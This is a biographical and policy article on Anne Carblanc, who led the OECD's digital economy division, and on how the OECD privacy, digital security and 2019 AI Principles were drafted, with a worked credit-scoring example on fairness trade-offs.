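# Anne Carblanc and the OECD AI Principles

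## Her career in data protection and how the OECD makes rules

Anne Carblanc is a French former judge and data protection official who headed the Digital Economy Policy Division at the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), a Paris-based body in which mostly rich democracies compare and coordinate policy. Her division served the committee of governments that proposed the OECD's AI Principles, which ministers adopted in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on artificial intelligence. Carblanc had no vote on the text, but she matters to AI policy because she ran the staff who prepared it and had by then worked for about two decades on the OECD's rules for privacy and digital security, which were the most readily available models when governments turned to AI.

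She has made few public statements, and the OECD seldom names the staff who work on its documents. Outsiders can trace the positions she has held with some confidence, but they mostly cannot tell which sentences she wrote in which texts.

### From the French courts to the OECD

The fullest account of her career is the Datasphere Initiative's *Anne Carblanc*, a short biography without dates. Carblanc is on the board of trustees of the Initiative, a global network concerned with how societies govern data. She spent ten years in the French justice system, as a judge in charge of criminal investigations and as head of the criminal law department in the Ministry of Justice. She then became Secretary General of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, and went from there to the OECD.

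France created the CNIL under a law of January 1978, and by the end of 1996 organisations had registered 507,054 computerised uses of personal data with it. Public bodies needed its opinion before they started a new one. According to the CNIL's *17e rapport d'activité 1996* (1997), a ministry could override an unfavourable opinion only with the agreement of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and none had ever done so. Of the 3,522 requests that the CNIL dealt with in 1996, 3,099 went through by default when the legal time limit ran out, and it refused only three. One was a plan to stop asking AIDS patients for their express consent to the use of their data and give them only a right to object.

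Seventeen commissioners took these decisions, and the secretary general was not one of them. The secretary general ran staff who examined the files and complaints before the commission deliberated. Carblanc therefore came to the OECD with experience of preparing decisions that other people took, which also describes her later job. She had probably left the CNIL by late 1996, because that year's organisation chart lists Joël Boyer, another magistrate, as secretary general for legal affairs. But the CNIL reorganised its services in the same year and may have divided an older post, so the date is a guess.

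The earliest dated record of her at the OECD is from September 1998, when she was the contact for the *Draft Ministerial Declaration on the Protection of Privacy on Global Networks* (1998). Three years later Carblanc (2001) wrote to two mailing lists of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, because she wanted to reach a company whose software worked with P3P, a format that lets a browser read a website's privacy policy. The phone number and email address on the company's site no longer worked. She explained that she dealt with privacy issues and that the OECD was studying privacy-enhancing technologies, which limit how much personal data a system collects or reveals. She signed as "Administrateur principal", a staff grade below head of division.

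By September 2013 she headed the Information, Communications and Consumer Policy Division. This was probably an older name for the unit she led in 2019, since the committee it served changed its name around that time. She had left the post by late November 2019.

### How a Recommendation comes about

The OECD's main tool in this field is the Council Recommendation. Recommendations are not legally binding, but the OECD expects the governments that sign up to them, called adherents, to follow them. Non-member countries may also adhere. The Council consists of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission, and committees of government delegates work under it. The committee for digital matters was called the Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy (ICCP) until 2013, then the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) until 2024, when it became the Digital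 Policy Committee. Its working parties handle particular subjects. The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, does research, drafting and organising for all these bodies.

A new rule begins with a request from governments. The 2013 privacy revision began in 2008, when ministers meeting in Seoul asked the OECD to reassess its 1980 guidelines. *The OECD Privacy Framework* (OECD, 2013) describes what followed. The OECD held three events and produced two reports in 2010 and 2011, after which its working party on security and privacy agreed on terms of reference. The working party then convened experts from governments, privacy authorities, universities, business, civil society and the internet's technical community, who met through 2011 and 2012. The working party turned the experts' work into proposed amendments, which the ICCP approved and the Council adopted on 11 July 2013.

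Who writes the text is harder to establish. The OECD credits drafts to a working party or a committee in its forewords. The Datasphere Initiative, where Carblanc is a trustee, credits her with having drafted laws, regulations and non-binding instruments on subjects that include digital security, privacy and AI. Both accounts can be true, since an official can write a draft that delegates then amend until the committee accepts it as its own. But the Datasphere Initiative's biography does not link her to any particular instrument, and it may overstate her role because organisations tend to describe their own trustees favourably.

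Four outside groups take part alongside the governments. BIAC represents business, TUAC trade unions, CSISAC civil society and ITAC internet engineers. They comment on drafts, attend meetings and nominate experts, but they have no vote. The Council then adopts the text by consensus, so a single government can block it. Staff therefore have good reason to find wording acceptable to all delegations well before a draft reaches the ambassadors.

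The last steps can be quick. The ICCP approved the 1998 privacy declaration at its meeting of 17 and 18 September, the Council was due to consider it on 30 September, and ministers were to receive it in Ottawa on 7 October. Follow-up after adoption is slower. The Council instructs the committee to monitor what adherents do and to report back, within five years for the 2013 privacy text and within three for the 2015 text on digital security. The OECD has no penalty for governments that do little, but they are under pressure because they have to account for themselves to their peers.

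A head of division has considerable influence in this process but almost no formal power. The OECD's current terms of reference for its AI expert groups date from after Carblanc's time, but they give a fair idea of that influence. Staff nominate each group's chairs, invite more experts when a viewpoint is missing, help set the direction of the work and write the meeting summaries. When the experts disagree, staff may still use the discussion in a report, though they must stay neutral about it. The expert groups themselves cannot take official decisions.

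OECD staff could decide little on their own. One example is the inventory of privacy-enhancing technologies that was the subject of Carblanc's 2001 email. Hall, an executive at a software industry association, wrote it in co-operation with the Secretariat (Hall, 2001). It set no rules and carried a notice that the views were the author's, but the ICCP still had to approve its release, which it did in October 2001. A division head who needed governments' consent to publish a background paper certainly could not decide what a Recommendation would contain. She could, however, present governments with a first draft and choose which experts they heard from.

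The Ottawa conference of 1998 is a good example of what that kind of work is for. Some governments wanted to protect privacy online by law, while others preferred to leave it to the market and to industry's own codes. In the declaration for which Carblanc was the contact, governments promised to "build bridges" between the two approaches. They would make sure that the OECD's privacy principles took effect online, whether through law, self-regulation, administrative measures or technology, and that people had some means of redress. Herwig Schlögl, then the OECD's Deputy Secretary-General, told a security forum in Oslo in October 2003 that the OECD's work had led the two camps to accept a mix of approaches. His remarks appear in proceedings that the OECD (2004) published with Carblanc as first contact. Schlögl was praising his own organisation, and a critic might add that each country already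 had such a mix. Still, the episode illustrates the OECD's method, in which governments agree on the result they want and leave one another free to choose the means.

### The Privacy Guidelines

The Ottawa ministers reaffirmed the OECD's 1980 Privacy Guidelines, the first privacy principles that governments had agreed on internationally. An expert group led by Michael Kirby, an Australian judge, drafted the guidelines eighteen years before the earliest dated record of Carblanc at the OECD. At their core are eight principles, most of them addressed to the "data controller", the party that decides what personal data to hold and how to use it.

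| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Collection limitation | Collect personal data within limits, by lawful and fair means and, where appropriate, with the person's knowledge or consent |
| Data quality | Keep data relevant to their purpose and, as far as the purpose needs it, accurate, complete and up to date |
| Purpose specification | State the purpose no later than the moment of collection, and keep later uses compatible with it |
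| Use limitation | Do not disclose or use data for other purposes without the person's consent or legal authority |
| Security safeguards | Take reasonable precautions against loss and against unauthorised access, use, change or disclosure |
| Openness | Make it easy to find out what data exist, what they are for and who controls them |
| Individual participation | Let people see data about themselves, get reasons for a refusal, and have wrong data corrected or erased |
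| Accountability | Answer for complying with the other seven |

The Guidelines were meant to protect trade as well as privacy, because governments feared that differing national laws would stop data from crossing borders. They set a minimum standard of protection and ask countries not to restrict the flow of data to places that meet it. They mention no particular technology, which helps explain why the principles remained useful after the internet arrived. They also allow exceptions on grounds such as national security, but ask that these be few and made public.

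When the experts returned to the eight principles in 2011 and 2012, they left them unchanged. They judged that the balance was still sound and that the problem was putting it into practice. Omer Tene, the consultant who served as the group's rapporteur, described the change in *The OECD heralds the arrival of the privacy profession* as a move from debating principles to working out how organisations carry them out. He was writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the people organisations would hire to do this work, which may partly explain his enthusiasm.

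Most of the new material expands on accountability, which the 1980 text covered in a single sentence. Under the 2013 text, a data controller should run a privacy management programme covering all the personal data under its control, including data that a contractor handles for it. The programme has to fit the size of the organisation and the sensitivity of its data, with safeguards based on an assessment of the risks to individuals. It also needs internal oversight, plans for handling inquiries and incidents, and regular updates. The controller should be ready to demonstrate the programme to a privacy authority, even when nothing has gone wrong. I think a regulator would say this last requirement matters most, because it lets an authority act before anyone is harmed.

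The rule on data breaches also weighs risk. The usual argument for requiring companies to report leaks is that they have little reason to disclose something that will hurt their reputation. The OECD accepted that argument but worried that reporting every small incident would overwhelm the authorities and lead the public to ignore the notices. It therefore said that controllers should tell an authority about significant breaches, and tell the people affected when a breach is likely to harm them. In *Revised OECD Privacy Guidelines Focus On Accountability, Notification of Breaches*, the blogger Dissent (2013) quoted a trade press report in which a practitioner named Proust contrasted this with the stricter regulation that the European Union was then drafting. Governments also took on duties, including having national privacy strategies and enforcement authorities with enough money and expertise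 to do the job.

An annex to the OECD's *Privacy Expert Group Report* lists issues that the experts raised but the review did not fully address. Marc Rotenberg, a member of the group, nonetheless called the Guidelines the most influential international framework in the field. His comment appears in *OECD Releases Updated Privacy Guidelines* (2013), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group that he then directed. His praise counts for less because he helped with the revision, though as a campaigner he had no obvious motive to flatter governments.

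Carblanc's part in the revision is unclear. In the foreword, the OECD credits Jennifer Stoddart, Canada's Privacy Commissioner, who chaired the experts, and Tene as rapporteur. It does not mention Carblanc there or in its history of the review. ITAC, the engineers' group, thanked Stoddart by name and the Secretariat only as a body. The evidence linking Carblanc to the text is a statement she made to the press in September 2013, as head of division, explaining that the new Guidelines took account of "a very important shift, to a data-driven economy". A month later, Bloomberg Law's *The OECD Updates its 1980 Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy* (2013) repeated her words without naming her. She was senior enough to present the revision in public, but the statement does not show whether she shaped it.

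### Digital security as an economic risk

The OECD applied the same thinking to security two years later. It had adopted guidelines on the security of information systems in 1992 and replaced them in 2002 with a version that called for a "culture of security", the subject of the Oslo forum. The OECD says the next review began in 2012. Jane Hamilton, a Canadian official who chaired the working party, writes in *Review of the OECD Security Guidelines* (2014) that it began in 2013 with an informal consultation of experts. CDEP approved the result on 25 June 2015, and the Council adopted it on 17 September.

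In the OECD's *Digital Security Risk Management for Economic and Social Prosperity* (2015), governments told organisations that their leaders should manage digital risks along with their other risks, rather than leave them to technicians, because a digital risk threatens whatever the organisation is trying to achieve. The drafters left out the word "cybersecurity" because they thought the prefix made such risks seem more special than they are.

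The Recommendation has eight principles. Four apply to everyone: people should understand digital risk, take responsibility for it according to their role, respect human rights in managing it, and co-operate across borders. The other four are for leaders and decision makers, who should assess risk continuously, choose security measures in proportion to it, consider innovation, and plan how to keep operating after an incident.

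In practice, an organisation first assesses what a threat could do to its activities, then decides whether to accept the risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else (by insurance, for instance) or avoid it by giving up the activity. It aims for a level of risk that is acceptable given the benefits, taking the interests of others into account. But the organisation making this judgement often enjoys the benefits itself, while its customers suffer much of the harm when data leak. The principles on responsibility and human rights address this, but they leave the judgement with the organisation.

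Writing for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, Runnegar welcomed an approach close to the society's own in *OECD’s New Approach For Digital Security Is A Major Milestone* (2015). EPIC supported the text for its emphasis on transparency and human rights. EPIC's *OECD Finalizes Risk Management Guidelines* (2015) quoted Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, as saying that "a totally secure digital environment is impossible".

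The OECD again does not credit Carblanc in the foreword. It says that Hamilton led the process with the support of the working party's bureau, and it thanks the delegations of governments, business, civil society and the technical community. The foreword does not list staff, so her absence does not show that she was uninvolved. The evidence linking her to the subject is the Oslo proceedings of 2004 and the general claim in her biography.

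The Council withdrew the 2015 text on 26 September 2022, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Digital Security Risk Management* (2015). By then it had already influenced AI policy. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites both the Privacy Guidelines and the digital security Recommendation in its preamble, and its principles include accountability and a continuous approach to managing risk.

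## How the AI Principles were written, 2016 to 2019

When Japan hosted the 2016 meeting of G7 ministers for information and communications technology, it suggested that the seven governments lead a discussion of international guidelines for AI research, which developers would then take into account. Masahiko Tominaga, a vice-minister at Japan's communications ministry, recalled the proposal at a panel in Geneva in December 2017, according to *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (Saez, 2018).

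The OECD held a forum on AI in November 2016 and a two-day conference in Paris in October 2017, with more than forty speakers. Shortly before the conference, G7 ministers meeting in Italy declared a shared vision of "human-centric" AI, and the adjective later appeared in the preamble of the AI Principles. At the conference, CSISAC (2017), the civil society group, urged the OECD to write a comprehensive framework for AI modeled on its Privacy Guidelines.

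OECD staff were more cautious. Karine Perset, an economist in Carblanc's division, told the Geneva panel that the OECD might work on a high-level, non-binding framework. A spokesperson told Saez that the OECD planned an analytical report for 2018 and that guidelines might follow. The guidelines actually came about a month before the report.

### The expert group

In May 2018 CDEP agreed to form an expert group, known as AIGO, to propose what the principles should cover, with a draft Recommendation to follow in 2019. The OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) describes the group as informal. The outcome was still not quite settled after the group's first meeting. *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence*, slides for parliamentarians by Perset and Nishigata (2018), has a question mark after "OECD Council Recommendation on AI".

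The OECD lists 55 participants in the expert group. Thirty-one came from the delegations of 23 countries and two from the European Commission. Business had four members, trade unions two, civil society two and the internet engineers one. The Secretariat invited the other thirteen, who were experts from universities such as MIT and Harvard, from UNESCO, and from companies including DeepMind and OpenAI. Wonki Min, a Korean vice-minister, chaired the group. He also chaired CDEP, and so led the governments that then negotiated over the group's proposals.

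Two subgroups worked on the concepts. Javier Juárez Mojica, a Mexican telecommunications regulator, and Marko Grobelnik, a Slovenian AI researcher, moderated the "What is AI" subgroup. Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of INRIA, a French research institute, moderated the subgroup on the AI system lifecycle.

AIGO met four times: in Paris in September and November 2018, at MIT in January 2019, and in Dubai in February. The Dubai meeting was meant to complete the discussion of a framework of principles, according to the World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group Meeting*. Governments then had about five weeks to agree on a Recommendation. CDEP drafted it from the group's final document, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the result at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. Pam Dixon, who directs the World Privacy Forum and sat in AIGO, wrote in *OECD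 draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (2019) that agreement came at about four o'clock on the Friday afternoon.

It is hard to tell how much the governments changed the expert group's proposals. *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which supplied two of the experts, says that the OECD reviewed the proposals and developed them into the AI Principles. The OECD's abstract of the group's own paper, *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, says only that the work "informed" the draft. One visible change is that the adopted text has two sets of principles, whereas the plan Perset and Nishigata showed in October 2018 had three: general ones, operational ones for designing and running AI, and ones for government policy. Most of the operational material probably went into the principle on robustness, security and safety, which covers record-keeping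 and risk management.

Ministers adopted the AI Principles on 22 May 2019. All 36 OECD members signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to an OECD press release published by AIhub as *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). None of those six countries had a member in AIGO. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, also outside the OECD, had members in AIGO but did not sign that day.

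### What counts as an AI system

The experts described an AI system as having three parts. Sensors collect data from the environment, an operational logic turns the data into an output, and actuators act on the output. The sensors and actuators can be people. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* gives the example of credit scoring, in which a system uses data about borrowers and rules written by people to produce a score that helps a lender decide whether to approve a loan.

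Governments adopted a shorter definition. An AI system is a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", with varying levels of autonomy. The definition describes what a system does and mentions no technique, so it covers programs of hand-written rules as well as neural networks. It fits systems that write text or make pictures less well, and the OECD revised it in 2023 partly with generative AI in mind.

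The lifecycle has four phases:

1. Design, data and models, which includes planning, collecting and processing data, and building the model
2. Verification and validation
3. Deployment
4. Operation and monitoring, during which the operator may decide to retire the system

The phases can overlap or repeat. Anyone who plays an active part in them is an "AI actor", including an organisation that only deploys a system someone else built. "Stakeholders" is a wider term that also covers everyone a system affects. If a bank buys software to score loan applicants, the bank is an AI actor and the applicants are stakeholders.

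### A credit score under the five principles

Under the first principle, on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, all stakeholders should pursue good outcomes for people and the planet, such as including underrepresented groups and reducing inequality. A bank could follow it by using an AI system to find reliable borrowers whom older methods overlooked. But the principle contains no measure of success, so a bank that refused most poor applicants could still argue that it was contributing to growth.

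Under the second principle, on human-centred values and fairness, the bank should respect human rights, including privacy and non-discrimination, and provide safeguards such as allowing a human to decide. Fairness is hard to apply because it has several meanings. The bank could keep sex and race out of the data, but other facts, such as where people live and what they buy, may stand in for them, and the bank can detect this only if it holds the sensitive data. The OECD's *Public policy considerations* (2019), a chapter of the book that accompanied the AI Principles, explains this problem and adds that the different notions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once.

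Suppose a bank's lending system assesses two groups of 1,000 applicants, and 200 people in the first group and 100 in the second would fail to repay. The system catches three quarters of the defaulters in each group, 150 and 75. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags really would default, so it flags 250 people in the first group and 125 in the second. It therefore wrongly flags 100 of the first group's 800 good payers (12.5%) but only 50 of the second group's 900 (5.6%). A good payer in the first group is more than twice as likely to be wrongly refused a loan, although the system is equally accurate for both groups by two sensible measures. The bank could equalise the rate of wrongful refusals only by giving up equality on one of the other measures. Ministers did not choose among these notions of fairness in the AI Principles, so the bank or its regulator has to choose.

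The third principle, on transparency and explainability, is more definite. The bank should tell applicants that they are dealing with an AI system, and give those it turns down plain information about the factors and logic behind the score so that they can challenge it. According to the OECD, an explanation usually needs to answer only one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether a particular factor decided the outcome, or why two similar applicants got different results. The bank has to plan for this, because a system built to report a single factor cannot later list all of them. An explanation simple enough to follow may also require a less accurate model. The principle does not specify how much accuracy to give up or who hears the applicant's challenge.

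The fourth principle covers robustness, security and safety. The system should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions. The bank should keep records of the data, processes and decisions so that it can trace what went wrong, and it should manage risks in every phase of the system's lifecycle. In practice, it would test the model before using it and keep checking the scores afterwards, since a recession may change who defaults. These steps don't address the harm that can build up when lenders, insurers and background-check firms all use the same few tools. One error can then count against the same person at each of them, and no single bank is likely to notice. The OECD raises this case and suggests that policy makers consider the total harm as well as the risk of each use.

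Under the last principle, accountability, AI actors should answer for whether the system works properly and for respecting the other principles, according to their roles. The bank, the software developer and perhaps the company that supplied the data all count as AI actors. If the data were wrong and the developer's tests missed the error, each can blame another. The principle has no rule for dividing the blame and does not cover legal liability or compensation.

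Four of the five principles also include a qualification about the context and the "state of art", meaning what is technically possible at the time. There is a good argument for leaving so much open, since forty-two governments with different laws had to agree, and the same words had to cover both bank loans and restaurant recommendations. The objection is that a company can claim to comply while doing almost anything. This objection is strongest for the fairness principle, because even a conscientious bank would not know which result to aim for. It is weaker for the transparency principle, because an outsider can check whether a refused applicant received usable reasons.

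### The recommendations to governments

The second half of the AI Principles is about policy. Governments should:

- invest in AI research, and in open datasets that are representative and respect privacy;
- build up the digital infrastructure that AI needs, along with ways of sharing data safely, such as data trusts;
- let developers test systems in controlled settings, and review existing rules so that they encourage innovation and competition;
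- train people and help workers whose jobs AI displaces;
- co-operate internationally on technical standards and on comparable ways of measuring AI.

The recommendations to governments are closer to an industrial policy than to a set of limits, and none calls for banning or licensing any use of AI. The Council also instructed CDEP to write practical guidance and to report on its progress by the end of 2019.

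### What unions, civil society and business wanted

The trade unions brought the longest list of concerns to the first AIGO meeting, and TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* sets them out. They complained that many policy proposals "start and end with education and training" and that some of the debates left out collective bargaining. CSISAC had stated its position at the 2017 conference, and its report of that event also covers the engineers' remarks. The clearest early statement from business is by Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft, who spoke on the Geneva panel and later joined AIGO.

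| Group | What it wanted | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Trade unions | Humans in command of AI, with a right of explanation | Human determination as an example of a safeguard, and information for challenging an outcome, but no stated right |
| Trade unions | Paid-for transition plans and collective bargaining | A "fair transition" through social dialogue, with no funding commitment and no mention of collective bargaining |
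| Trade unions | Audits for bias, and compulsory simulation and validation in testing | Validation as a lifecycle phase, with no duty to audit |
| Civil society | Algorithmic transparency and a framework like the Privacy Guidelines | Such a framework, with explanations of outcomes but no publication of algorithms |
| Internet engineers | Standards and certification for algorithms | Support for technical standards, but no certification |
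| Microsoft | Practical rather than high-level principles, research funding and available data | High-level principles with guidance to follow, and support for research and open data |

The unions did well at getting their concerns mentioned, but less well at securing anything that would cost money or bind an employer. The adopted text covers labour rights, job quality and the safety of workers, and states that people should know when they are dealing with AI, "including in the workplace". It is uncertain how much of this wording came from the unions, because some governments had similar concerns. Germany's member of AIGO, for example, came from its labour ministry.

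Business lobbyists were pleased with their part. USCIB, an American business association, reported that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft "actively shaped" the Recommendation, and that delegates and stakeholders uniformly praised it when CDEP met in July 2019. USCIB had reason to tell its members that their work paid off, but civil society was satisfied too. In *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019), EPIC, a campaign group whose director had sat in AIGO, stressed the requirements for fairness, accountability and transparency. Such wide agreement was easier to reach because the text is not binding and leaves out the hardest choices.

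### What came from the Privacy Guidelines

CSISAC had asked for something like the Privacy Guidelines, and the AI Principles closely resemble them. Both texts have short principles, no penalties, and a second part on national policy and international co-operation. Accountability is the last principle in both, but the Privacy Guidelines place it on a single data controller, whereas the AI Principles spread it over all the actors in an AI system's lifecycle. This fairly reflects how companies build AI, but it makes it harder for an injured person to know whom to hold responsible.

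Transparency grew out of two older principles, openness and individual participation. Under the Privacy Guidelines, a loan applicant can see the data a bank holds and have a wrong income figure corrected. Under the AI Principles, the applicant should also be able to contest a score that the system calculated from correct data. This is probably the largest gain for individuals, since much of the harm from a scoring system comes from its inferences. Risk management came from the 2013 revision of the Privacy Guidelines and the 2015 text on digital security. Governments extended it to bias and safety and applied it to each phase of the AI lifecycle.

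Collection limitation, purpose specification and use limitation, three of the eight principles in the Privacy Guidelines, have no counterpart of their own in the AI Principles. Privacy and data protection appear instead among the values that AI actors should respect. OECD staff knew that AI challenged these three principles, and Perset and Nishigata had listed them as such in their slides. Developers want as much data as they can get, and often cannot foresee what a model will find in it. Data without names may not stay anonymous either. The OECD cites researchers who in 2007 identified individual Netflix customers by matching supposedly anonymous rental records with public film reviews. Governments did not give up the three limits, since the Privacy Guidelines remained in force alongside the AI Principles. But they did not resolve how a developer can follow these limits while gathering the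 large datasets that the same governments wanted to encourage.

Much of the rest was new for the OECD's digital rules, including the concern with inequality and the environment, the provisions on work, and the definition of a technology. Governments clarified what the AI Principles cover by defining AI systems, but they then had to keep the definition up to date.

### Carblanc's documented part

Carblanc is not on the list of AIGO members, but neither is any other serving OECD official, so her absence does not mean that she was not involved in the work.

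*Artificial Intelligence in Society*, the companion book the OECD published in June 2019, does name Carblanc. Its acknowledgements list Perset, Nishigata and Aranda, all from the Digital Economy Policy Division, as the core authors, and Perset also as editor and co-ordinator. Carblanc, Andrew Wyckoff and his deputy Dirk Pilat "provided leadership and oversight". Seven other people researched and drafted parts of the book, CDEP delegates made amendments, and Japan's communications ministry supported the project. The acknowledgements credit Carblanc with supervising the book, but they are not evidence that she wrote any of it, still less the Recommendation, which is a separate text.

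Dixon's note of March 2019 is better evidence, because it concerns the Recommendation itself. Dixon thanked Carblanc for inviting the World Privacy Forum to the CDEP meetings where governments were negotiating the text. She also credited Wyckoff, Min and Carblanc with "extraordinary leadership and skill" in bringing the work to a successful conclusion. Thank-you notes tend to be generous, and Dixon was writing as a guest. Still, Wyckoff and Carblanc are the only OECD staff she named, and the invitation shows that Carblanc helped decide who attended the meetings. Perset and Nishigata seem to have handled more of the daily work on AI, since they gave the presentations and wrote most of the book.

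None of this shows who drafted the wording. *Scoping the OECD AI principles* (OECD, 2019) was published in November, six months after ministers adopted the Recommendation, and a library catalogue lists the OECD itself as the author.

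## What she has said in public about trust, AI and shared policy

Carblanc's longest public remarks come from two sessions she chaired at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss the internet without taking decisions. Both sessions were about an OECD ministers' meeting on the digital economy, held in Cancún, Mexico, in June 2016. She previewed it in João Pessoa, Brazil, on 13 November 2015, and looked back on it in Jalisco, Mexico, in December 2016.

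The only records of the two sessions are live captions, which give the gist of what she said but not her exact words. In 2016 the captioner attributed a speech to her that must have come from the internet engineers' representative, since the speaker pledges the technical community's support. Carblanc was also presenting her employer's work, and as chair she asked more questions than she answered. The captions are decent evidence of what she chose to emphasise but weaker evidence of what she personally believed.

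### Planning the Cancún ministerial

According to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *2015 11 13 Open Forum* (2015), Carblanc said in João Pessoa that the OECD seldom organised such conferences. It had held one in Ottawa in 1998 and another in Seoul in 2008. She expected the 34 countries that were then members and 19 others to attend in Cancún. Business, unions, civil society and engineers would hold a day of forums there before the ministers met to discuss internet openness and innovation, connectivity, trust, and jobs and skills.

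She said policymakers had begun to worry about whether the internet was creating or destroying jobs, so ministers of labour and education would join the ministers in charge of digital matters. She called this a first attempt to push for co-operation across whole governments, which they would need as the digital economy spread into everything else. She was announcing a plan rather than asking for one, and it is unclear whose idea it was.

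She then pressed the panel for results. Nicolas Seidler, speaking for the engineers' group ITAC, listed trust, security, a larger supply of internet addresses and open standards, and she asked how he would turn these into a ministerial declaration. When Marc Rotenberg of EPIC said that civil society would concentrate on human rights, she asked for a more precise outcome. She explained that there was still time for suggestions because "we are developing the programme and the declaration". She said this seven months before ministers adopted the declaration. If the captions are right, she saw it as partly her staff's work, although "we" could also have included the government delegates.

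Some of the replies were specific. Mike Nelson, who worked for the internet company Cloudflare, recalled that ministers in Ottawa had agreed in a few sentences not to charge customs duties on data and software crossing borders. He wanted an equally clear statement on laws that force companies to keep data inside a country. Meryem Marzouki, a civil society participant speaking for herself, asked for a common framework for data protection and clarity about when online intermediaries are liable for what their users do. Tracey Weisler, an American regulator who chaired an OECD working party, hoped that ministers would not reach a consensus, because they might go home from a good debate doubting their own policies. Carblanc did not take sides, but she told Nelson it made sense to work out what the ministers' most important statement would be.

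She said more about small businesses. Most companies in Europe and the United States had internet access, she said, but many small ones used it for little more than email and a website, and lagged in using planning software and the cloud. She thought this mattered because young, innovative firms create the most jobs. Her argument has a gap, since job creation by young firms does not show that an old family firm would hire more people if it moved its accounts to the cloud. But it shows how closely she connected digital policy with growth and employment.

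Joseph Alhadeff, who represented business through BIAC, joked that he, Rotenberg and Nelson had sat in the same rooms since the early days while Carblanc tried to herd them in a direction, which is probably close to what her job involved.

### Trust as a precondition

In December 2016, according to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2016* (2016), she counted more than 1,000 participants and 36 economies at the ministerial in Cancún. She said that better digital security and privacy were basic preconditions for the digital economy, and that the ministerial's declaration strongly supported bringing privacy to the attention of the highest level of government. She also stressed that the OECD had involved outside groups both in identifying the issues and in carrying out the policies.

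Calling privacy a precondition is a stronger claim than saying governments should balance it against growth. If people will not use services they distrust, a government that weakens privacy to help business will end up harming business. Rotenberg had made a similar argument in João Pessoa, where he said that privacy enables information to flow freely, so it is a mistake to treat the two as a trade-off. According to EPIC (2016), he repeated the point at the ministerial, telling governments that they could not trade human rights against innovation.

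Alhadeff also spoke of trust, but in a different sense. He suggested that organisations could earn it through risk management, as in the digital security Recommendation that the OECD had adopted two months before the João Pessoa session. That method still weighs risk against benefit. Carblanc's wording was closer to Rotenberg's, but she was helping to promote a security policy closer to Alhadeff's view. She did not explain in either session what a government should do when a profitable use of data reduces privacy and customers do not seem to mind.

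Carblanc shared this idea with others. The OECD's *Information security and privacy* page describes privacy as a condition for personal data to flow freely across borders, and in Cancún a French minister said much the same about trust in general. Everyone could agree that trust was essential, partly because the claim left open what trust required.

### The unions' objection about platforms

Anna Byhovskaya of TUAC, the trade union group, made the sharpest challenge in the 2016 session. She welcomed much of the declaration, including its emphasis on good-quality jobs and its warning that digitalisation could increase inequality. But she thought the ministers had given an "unfiltered endorsement of platforms", the online services that match customers with drivers, cleaners or other suppliers. She said that platforms differed, but that some weakened competition, caused problems for tax authorities,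 and made workers bid against one another for tasks, which pushed down wages. She wanted regulation that dealt with these risks while helping the technology to spread.

The declaration partly supports her objection. One panellist (the captions name Rotenberg, but it was almost certainly Alhadeff) went through its nine recommendations and summarised part of the text as a call to capitalise on opportunities from new technologies, platforms and applications while lowering barriers between countries. The ministerial's agenda may have made it more likely that platforms would be presented as an opportunity. In Carblanc's outline of November 2015, the sharing economy came under consumer trust, and the sessions on jobs were about the demand for labour and skills. Neither topic led directly to the question of how platforms treat the people who work through them. Rotenberg raised that question at the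 time, noting that the panel's labour colleague was absent and asking ministers to look closely at the "Uber economy", in which companies collect a great deal of data on individual workers.

This is a problem for the view that trust supports growth. Passengers' trust may help a ride-hailing company grow quickly without helping its drivers, who may earn less each year. Even if the view is correct, it does not answer the union's complaint, because it concerns the people who use a service and not those who supply it.

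Carblanc is not recorded as answering Byhovskaya directly, but in the second half of the session she presented a project that partly addressed the complaint. Over 2017 and 2018, the OECD would study digitalisation across all its policy areas, involving the committees on tax, trade and labour. She explained that policies within the same government sometimes conflicted, such as an innovation policy working against a trade policy. The project would end with a framework for governments to co-ordinate their policies from the start. She asked each panellist what the project's main result should be.

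Byhovskaya, the union representative, supported the project because she, too, saw ministries working in isolation. She asked the OECD to find out where new jobs would come from, to use its existing work on tax and responsible business conduct, and to study technologies one by one, including artificial intelligence. She was the one who brought up AI in the session, although the OECD had held its first AI forum three weeks earlier and its *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* lists Carblanc as a contact.

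Carblanc also repeatedly said that governments should make policy together with the people it affects. The unions had a large delegation in Cancún and a seat on the panel, and they used both, but they still thought the declaration was too favourable to platforms. A speaker from the technical community, probably Tarik Kamel, distinguished bodies where outsiders join the discussion from bodies where they also share in the decision. The OECD is the first kind. Rotenberg defended its model anyway, because the outside groups are clearly defined and the talks end with a finished text on a fixed date. He asked only that civil society have the same access as business.

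A participant from an African organisation asked how African countries could take part, and Carblanc replied that the list of participating countries reflected their involvement in the preparatory work. The year before, she had said that the OECD was thinking of inviting some African countries or associations. Her answer makes practical sense, since a country that has followed the preparations can contribute more. But it favours those already involved over others who are affected. Platform workers, many of whom belong to no union, are at a similar disadvantage.

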